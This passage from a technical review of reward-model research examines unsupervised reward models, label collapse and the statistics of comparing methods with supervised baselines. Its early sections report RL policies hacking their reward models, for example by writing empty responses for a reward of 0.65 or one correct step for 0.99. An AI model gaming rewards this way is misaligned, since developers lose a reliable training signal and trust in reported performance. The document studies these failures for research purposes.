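| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | no usable policy | 54.3% | before 50 | not seen |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8% | 47.3% | after several hundred | not seen |

Where exploitation occurred, the accuracy is that of the last policy saved before it began. Both 7-billion-parameter policies trained on the supervised model's scores broke down before any saved version was worth testing.

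The policies also exploited the two reward models in different ways. Against the supervised model, they learned to write nothing, or only blank lines, and still received a reward of about 0.65. Against the unsupervised model, the Qwen2.5-7B policy learned to write one correct opening step and stop. When asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3 for n, it explained that there were two cases, gave both equations and stopped, and it received a reward of 0.99. This makes sense because the training method uses roughly the lowest step score as the reward for the whole response, and a response with only one step has no later step that could lower it.

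To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another reward model by the ordinary supervised method, but on labels generated by the unsupervised model. The policy no longer wrote empty responses, but it exploited this reward model by putting the entire solution into a single step. The vulnerability to empty responses therefore seems to come from the human labels in PRM800K and not from supervised training itself, though the experiment does not show what about those labels causes it.

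This is evidence that a less accurate source of labels can give a more robust reward model, but it is narrow. All the policies come from one family, the supervised results appear to come from a single reward model, and a simple rule against empty responses would have prevented the failure. Rewarding correct final answers on 10% of the problems did not reliably help, and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy began exploiting the supervised model even earlier.

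### Collapse to uniform labels

Methods that reward predictability all have a trivial answer, which is to give every example the same label. On Alpaca, ICM almost always did this when run without its consistency rule. The joint score for mathematical solutions has two trivial answers, marking the first step wrong in every solution and marking every solution as free of errors. Gadetsky and colleagues subtract a penalty when these two answers make up more than about three-quarters of a batch. This works only because they can assume that real solutions vary more than that.

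The danger is greater when the policy supplies its own reward and both change together. In a common form, the policy answers a problem several times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the majority. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares training on true answers, on majority answers, and on majority answers with the wrong ones removed. Training on all the majority answers improved the policy at first, but the gains quickly disappeared. The majority was right less and less often before the sharp decline. Removing the wrong answers kept training stable, so the wrong labels were the main cause of the decline, but removing them requires knowing the true answers.

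*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that rewards of this kind eventually collapsed regardless of the training settings, though in different ways. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response favours short responses. If each word has a probability of 90%, a ten-word response has a probability of 35% and a hundred-word response has a probability of 0.003%. Rewards that average over the response encouraged repetitive padding. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade.

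At the extreme, the policy gives the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this to all problems sharing one network, so that reinforcing an answer to one problem also makes it more likely on others. In the paper's mathematical model, this shared drift grows when, on average across problems, a small rise in an answer's probability strengthens the push towards it. The paper also cites an earlier finding that training was stable on up to 128 problems but led to reward hacking on 512 or more.

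ICM and the unsupervised process reward model avoid this feedback loop by finishing the reward model before they train the policy. However, a fixed reward model is still vulnerable to ordinary overoptimisation. The main advantage of such methods under policy-induced shift is that a developer could relabel the latest policy's responses without human work. But if the labels came from the policy itself, the feedback loop would return. Neither team tried relabelling during policy training.

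### Coherent but wrong labels

Labels can be varied, free of contradictions and easy to predict from one another, yet follow the wrong rule, as in the second row of the four-claim example. To show this, Wen and colleagues generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. When the prompt asked only which poem was better, ICM did no better than guessing. Nothing a model learns in pretraining marks poems that mention the sun as better, though a person could state the preference in one sentence. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the same researchers' summary of the first version, says that ICM gives limited control over the resulting model and still needs human input, such as a description of the task.

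*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account of where the training signal comes from. It defines coherence, a close variant of which is used in ICM, as the log-probability that a pretrained model gives to a whole set of answers, found by predicting each answer from the previous ones. The most coherent set is the one with the shortest description, given what the model learned in pretraining. If the model gives a probability of 0.5 to a set of answers that follows a popular belief and 0.125 to the correct set, their descriptions take 1 and 3 bits, so the search selects the first set.

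Qiu and colleagues prove that, when coherence supplements some labelled examples, a pretrained model that better matches the true source of the answers gives a better worst-case guarantee of accuracy. For methods without labels, they only conjecture when coherence gives the same result. They consider the whole pipeline semi-supervised because the pretraining text already contains the supervision.

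ICM's mistakes are therefore likely to be systematic. Wen and colleagues compared its labels with true labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. ICM's labels always led to better results, which they attribute to a closer fit with the model's understanding of the task. This fit helps when that understanding is mostly right, but a reward model can learn the errors in it as easily as the correct parts, and a policy can then exploit them.

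*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a more prominent feature displaces the intended one. The experiments used bootstrapped prompting and several kinds of probe, including CCS, but not ICM or fine-tuning. Bootstrapping had earlier produced labels about as accurate as ICM's, so the results probably apply to ICM too.

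In one test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem after reading that a professor favoured one of the answers, which was picked at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for most methods. Adding odd punctuation to one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points in most cases, and changing its tense made a difference of less than 2, so more prominent features did more harm. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods produced labels that followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy.

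Unbalanced training data also limited performance. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded malware. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained instead on labelled comparisons of numbers, a far easier task, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model. Preference data largely avoids this problem, because listing each pair in both orders makes half the claims true. The problem remains for step-by-step checking, because a capable policy may make very few errors.

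The methods were also overconfident when there was no right answer. On a mixture of mathematics and political opinions, they were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. Many preference pairs are partly matters of taste, so a reward model trained on labels from these methods could learn a wide score gap between responses where people would disagree about which is better. Combining several unsupervised predictors, or adding labels from an easier task, helped in some tests but not reliably.

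Canavan and colleagues call these failures silent. Developers most need label-free methods when nobody can check the answers, but in those cases a coherent set of wrong labels looks the same as a correct one. Even a few human labels can help if they are for the right examples. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses ICM to predict how different groups would answer survey questions, then has a person answer the questions on which ICM is least confident. The method holds those answers fixed and runs ICM again. With four human labels for each of the three groups it had predicted worst, accuracy rose substantially, by 33% for Nigeria, while the coherence of the labels fell, so the most coherent labels for those groups had not been the most accurate. The other groups showed no significant change.

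## How gains over supervised baselines are measured

Most claims that a method can replace or improve on human labels rest on a comparison with a supervised baseline. Researchers compare reward models by their accuracy on labelled pairs, by the responses they pick in best-of-N sampling, or by the quality of a policy trained on their scores. These measures can rank reward models differently. A small gain on any of them can also come from chance, or from a difference between the models other than the method being tested.

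### Accuracy, best-of-N and trained policies

Pairwise accuracy is the easiest metric to compute, since it needs only a labelled test set and no policy. It measures only which of two answers the reward model scores higher, not by how much. RewardBench 2 partly corrects for this with questions that have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well on these, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the spread among the right answers' scores.

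Best-of-N sampling tests a reward model on responses generated by a real policy. Only the top-ranked response is scored, so mistakes further down the ranking don't affect the result. The measured accuracy cannot exceed the share of prompts for which at least one of the N responses is correct.

Training a policy on the reward model is the test closest to how developers use one, but training takes a lot of compute. The result also depends on the starting policy, the reinforcement-learning settings and when training stops.

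Malik and colleagues measured how well accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicts the results of best-of-16 sampling and of policy training. For best-of-16 sampling on seven tasks, the correlation across 113 reward models was 0.87. The benchmark predicted the performance of trained policies much less well. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and training with reward models that suited it raised the average to roughly 60, whether those models had scored 49.8% or 68.5% on RewardBench 2. Weaker reward models produced worse policies, so the benchmark can help a developer reject a bad reward model but not choose among decent ones.

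The comparison uses the best checkpoint from each set of training runs. This is reasonable for finding out how good a policy can get, but it hides overoptimisation, which appears as a decline late in training. A reward model whose policy peaks early and then collapses can look as good as one whose policy stays stable.

Other researchers have found the same disagreement between measures, which *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the "proxy gap". In *R-Align*, the accuracy of generative reward models' verdicts correlated only weakly with the quality of the policies trained with those models. A score that also considered whether the models' written reasons were sound correlated much more strongly with policy quality, at 0.95 on one benchmark.

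### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain part of this gap. Reinforcement learning can only make one response more likely than another if their scores differ, so the speed of training depends on how widely the scores are spread over the responses the policy actually writes. They measure this spread by the reward variance,

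V = ½ · E[ (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))² ],

where y and y′ are two responses that the policy writes independently to the prompt x.

Suppose a policy writes responses A, B and C equally often, and their true quality is 1, 0.5 and 0. One reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, so it ranks every pair correctly. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, so it ranks B and C in the wrong order and its accuracy is 67%. If training can adjust the probability of each response separately and there is no KL penalty, the average true quality of the policy's responses at first rises 25 times as fast with the less accurate model. Given enough time, the policy would converge to A with either model.

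Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower limit proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The limit applies to gains in true quality as well as in the reward model's score. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while an almost completely inaccurate one is fast, provided the inaccurate one scores a single good response far above the rest. This second proof assumes that every response has its own adjustable parameter, which is not true of a language model.

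Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise their variance a hundredfold but also amplify the noise in the training signal. In preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the pattern. A reward model can also have a wide range of scores overall yet score all of the current policy's outputs almost equally, for instance if most of that range separates fluent text from gibberish.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated a strong public reward model as the ground truth and trained their own reward models on its labels. They varied the share of training prompts whose response pairs came from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of other models' responses. They also made a version of the ground-truth model with smaller gaps between scores but the same rankings.

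| Training pairs from the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| True standard, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the compressed standard raised true reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate reward models. After one pass through the prompts, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise best, with a correlation of 0.94. The comparison covers only a handful of reward models, and the correlation with accuracy is negative partly because the compressed standard was built to be accurate and slow.

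Reward model accuracy matters more as training continues. The imperfect reward models stopped improving the policy sooner, and true reward could then fall. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy. In best-of-N sampling, where only the reward model's ranking of the responses matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

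The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, and none was best for all of them. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4%, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Policies trained with it gained the most on the reward it assigned, but not on true reward.

A method can therefore beat its baseline after a fixed number of training steps because it widens the score gaps, without being more robust. This could explain some of the gains from MetaRM, which widens the gaps on the policy's responses by design. To separate faster learning from robustness, researchers need to follow both policies until their performance levels off or declines.

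### What a fair baseline holds equal

A comparison isolates a method's effect only if the baseline is the same in every other respect. Of these, the backbone often matters most. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct were more accurate on mathematics than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Even two backbones tuned from the same pretrained Llama model produced reward models with different strengths.

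The method and its baseline should also use the same training data, including the prompts, the responses and the number of labels. They should use the same amount of computation and the same number of rounds, because a second reward model or a second policy can improve results by itself. Several methods for retraining on the policy's outputs were compared with a baseline that stopped after one round.

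Differences in tuning are easier to overlook. Developers usually train reward models for one pass through the data to avoid overfitting, but 8 of the 18 best models that Malik and colleagues trained were trained for two. A baseline trained for only one may therefore be weaker than it needs to be. Trying more settings also raises the best score by chance. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the best of ten equally good settings will beat a single run by about 1.5 points on average.

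### A gain of 2.3 points on 805 prompts

Lang and colleagues' multi-view loss raised the win rate on AlpacaFarm from 46.8% to 49.1%. If the two policies' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√( 0.491 × 0.509 / 805 + 0.468 × 0.532 / 805 ) = 0.025,

or 2.5 points. The gain is smaller than one standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.6 to +7.2 points. It would take about 3,800 prompts for a gain of this size to reach two standard errors.

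The smaller test sets add little evidence because their gains are smaller than the standard errors. The gain was 1 point on LLMBar's 100 prompts, with a standard error of about 7, and 3.8 points on Vicuna's 80 prompts, with a standard error of nearly 8. The Vicuna result is also not separate evidence, because AlpacaFarm's 805 prompts include prompts from Vicuna.

Both policies answered the same prompts, so their results are not really independent, and a paired analysis could use this. It counts only the prompts on which one policy beat the reference model and the other lost to it. If the policy with the new loss were the only winner on 90 prompts and the PPO policy on 71, the difference would be 19 prompts, or about 2.4 points. Its standard error would be roughly √161 / 805, or 1.6 points, so the gain would be 1.5 standard errors. A 19-prompt difference would reach two standard errors only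 if the results differed on no more than about a tenth of the prompts, which seems unlikely for two separately trained policies whose answers involve random sampling.

Lang and colleagues report only totals, so readers cannot do this calculation. Even a paired result would apply only to two particular policies, so researchers would have to repeat the training several times to compare the methods. The gain may well be real, since every reported comparison with PPO favours the new loss, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

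### An untrained scoring head as a control

Fan and colleagues used their web-trained reward model, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to train two Llama policies on mathematics. As a control, they trained the same policies with a reward model that had the same backbone but a scoring head with random, untrained weights. They also used the two Skywork reward models from their best-of-N tests. The table gives the policies' accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

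| Reward model | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8% | 78.9% | 42.3% | 87.6% |
| Untrained head | 39.9% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 87.9% |
| Trained on web text | 42.0% | 82.3% | 43.7% | 88.6% |
| Skywork, 3B | 43.9% | 81.9% | 46.5% | 88.4% |
| Skywork, 8B | 41.9% | 83.3% | 44.7% | 88.2% |

The 3-billion-parameter policy gained 15.2 points on MATH with the web-trained reward model and 13.1 with the untrained head, so training on web text accounts for only 2.1 points of the gain. In the other three columns it accounts for 0.7 to 1.1 points.

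The standard test sets have 5,000 problems for MATH and 1,319 for GSM8K. If Fan and colleagues used all of them, the unpaired standard error of a difference is about 1 point on MATH and between 1.2 and 1.5 points on GSM8K. Only the 2.1-point difference reaches two standard errors, and these standard errors don't include variation between training runs. The trained reward model did better than the control in all four columns, which is encouraging, but the four results are not independent because they all use the same reward model and the same random head.

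The untrained head's success is odd. Reversing the signs of a linear head's weights reverses all its rankings, so a random head is as likely to favour wrong answers as right ones. This one may have favoured right answers by luck, for example because it favoured complete answers. Fan and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens, so a policy could have gained a lot just by learning to finish in time. Training policies with several random heads would show how much of the gain depended on luck.

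The comparison with Skywork changes the backbone as well as the training data. A matched baseline would be Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on Skywork's preference pairs. The difference in backbones could have helped Skywork, since its reward models and the policies all come from the Llama family. Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch between a reward model and the policy can greatly reduce the policy's gains.

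Benchmark accuracy was also a poor predictor of policy performance in these results. The web-trained reward model scored at least 17 points below both Skywork models on RewardBench 2, yet the policies in each column finished within 3 points of one another. The smaller, less accurate Skywork model produced the better policy of the two in three of the four columns.

### A test on which all the reward models tie

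Gadetsky and colleagues compared their unsupervised process reward model with nine supervised ones at picking the best of eight answers to mathematics problems. The unsupervised model averaged 60.1% on three benchmarks. The supervised models, which used several backbones and kinds of label, all averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%.

Such a narrow range is more informative about the test than about the unsupervised model. At least one of the eight answers was right on 69.1% of the problems, so every reward model picked a wrong answer when a right one was available on at least 8% of the problems. The comparison does not include a random pick or a majority vote, so it does not show how much any of the reward models helped. Chance could also account for much of the range. If results on the three benchmarks vary independently, the unsupervised model's average varies by about 0.8 points between random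 seeds, as much as the whole range.

One of the nine supervised models is a much more informative baseline than the others because it shares the unsupervised model's backbone and training solutions. It scored 60.0% on the best-of-eight test, again tying with the unsupervised model, but policies exploited it much more readily. The exploitation recurred in repeated runs with three different policies, so an unlucky run is unlikely to explain it.

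The accuracy of the trained policies is weaker evidence. With the smallest policy, the unsupervised model led by 1.5 points on average but was 1.2 points behind on MATH-500 and 4.0 ahead on Minerva Math, so most of the lead came from one benchmark. The two policies had also trained for different lengths of time, because the supervised one's score comes from before exploitation began.

Even this control is not perfectly matched. The unsupervised model took 5.5 hours to train on eight GPUs and the supervised one took 4.25, but that difference probably matters less than the number of training steps. The unsupervised model's settings amount to about 5.1 million step predictions. If the supervised model trained for as long, it saw PRM800K's roughly 800,000 human labels about six times and may have memorised some of their errors. Tuning the supervised baseline separately would test this, as would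 training several reward models of each kind, since repeated policy runs against one reward model cannot show whether another would fail in the same way.

### Supervision that remains in unsupervised methods

A method whose loss uses no preference labels can still benefit from human judgement elsewhere, most commonly through an instruction-tuned backbone. Gadetsky and colleagues claim only about their backbone that its developers had not trained it on labels for the correctness of reasoning steps. The developers had still tuned it to give good answers, which probably helps it identify them. PRM800K's creators had also chosen the problems and divided the solutions into steps for human labelling.

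The training text can also reflect human judgement. Fan and colleagues attribute FineMath's advantage over another web collection to its better mathematical content. They did not test unfiltered web pages, so their results do not show how well the method would work on them.

Researchers also use labels to choose between versions of a model. For example, Fan and colleagues report peak gains on RewardBench 2 and take their policy scores from the best of five passes through the training data. A developer without labelled test data could not find these peaks. Gadetsky and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the strength of their entropy bonus according to whether the model's predictions had collapsed, which they could check without labels.

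Choosing the best of 16 checkpoints uses only 4 bits of information, but a few bits can change accuracy a lot. In Contrast-Consistent Search, one bit determines which output means "true", and getting it wrong turns 71% accuracy into 29%. If a method uses 500 labelled pairs to choose its settings, a fair baseline would be allowed to train on those pairs.

The source of supervision also affects which claim a result supports. A developer who already has an instruction-tuned model and a filtered corpus may only want to know whether more preference labels are worth buying, and a method that relies on that model and corpus is acceptable for this purpose. Such a method cannot show that a reward model could learn human preferences without human help. Showing that would require a backbone that has only been pretrained and settings chosen without labels.

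### A test that would isolate robustness to shift

None of the three comparisons measures whether a reward model stays accurate as the policy changes. A direct test would start with a policy trained against a reward model outside the comparison, so that none of the reward models being tested had influenced its responses. Researchers would save this policy at several KL distances from its starting point, such as 0, 5, 10 and 20 nats, and have people compare pairs of responses from each saved version. Every reward model being tested would then score the same responses.

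The reward models would share a backbone, a computing budget and a limit on the number of settings tried. They would differ only in their training data and method.

| Reward model | Labels on the starting policy's responses | Later policies' responses | Labels on the later responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | Yes | No | No |
| Retrained baseline | Yes, for as many rounds as the new method | No | No |
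| New method | Yes, or none if unsupervised | If the method uses them | No |
| Fresh-label baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The retrained baseline measures the effect of extra rounds alone, and an untrained head would measure the backbone's contribution. The fresh-label baseline, trained on labels from the shifted distribution, shows how much improvement is possible. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, drawing all the training pairs from the policy's own responses raised accuracy on those responses by 7.3 points. If the retrained baseline is right on 60% of the later pairs, the new method on 63% and the fresh-label baseline on 68%, the new method has closed three-eighths of the gap between the two baselines. The fresh labels must come from different prompts than the test pairs, and the total number of labels should be reported for every model.

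The test should compare how much accuracy each method loses, as well as its accuracy on the later responses. Suppose the retrained baseline's accuracy falls from 70% at the starting point to 60% at 10 nats. A method that falls from 73% to 63% is more accurate throughout but no more robust, because it also loses 10 points. A method that falls from 70% to 63% is more robust, because it loses only 7. The test should also record calibration error and reward variance at each distance, since either can change while accuracy stays the same.

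If the two reward models disagree on a fifth of the pairs, about 1,750 labelled pairs at each distance would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy. Detecting a 3-point difference in how much accuracy falls between two distances would take about twice as many pairs at each, because it combines the sampling errors from both. Researchers would choose all settings using only labels from the starting distribution, and would train each kind of reward model with several random seeds.

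A second stage would train new policies against each reward model, because a policy may find errors in the reward model that the shared responses did not reveal. The scores would need a common scale, and each reward model would need several policy runs. People would judge the policies at matching KL distances and at the end of training, without selecting the best checkpoint. A robust reward model should stay accurate for longer than the retrained baseline in the first stage, and its policies should keep improving at KL distances where the baseline's policies have begun to get worse.
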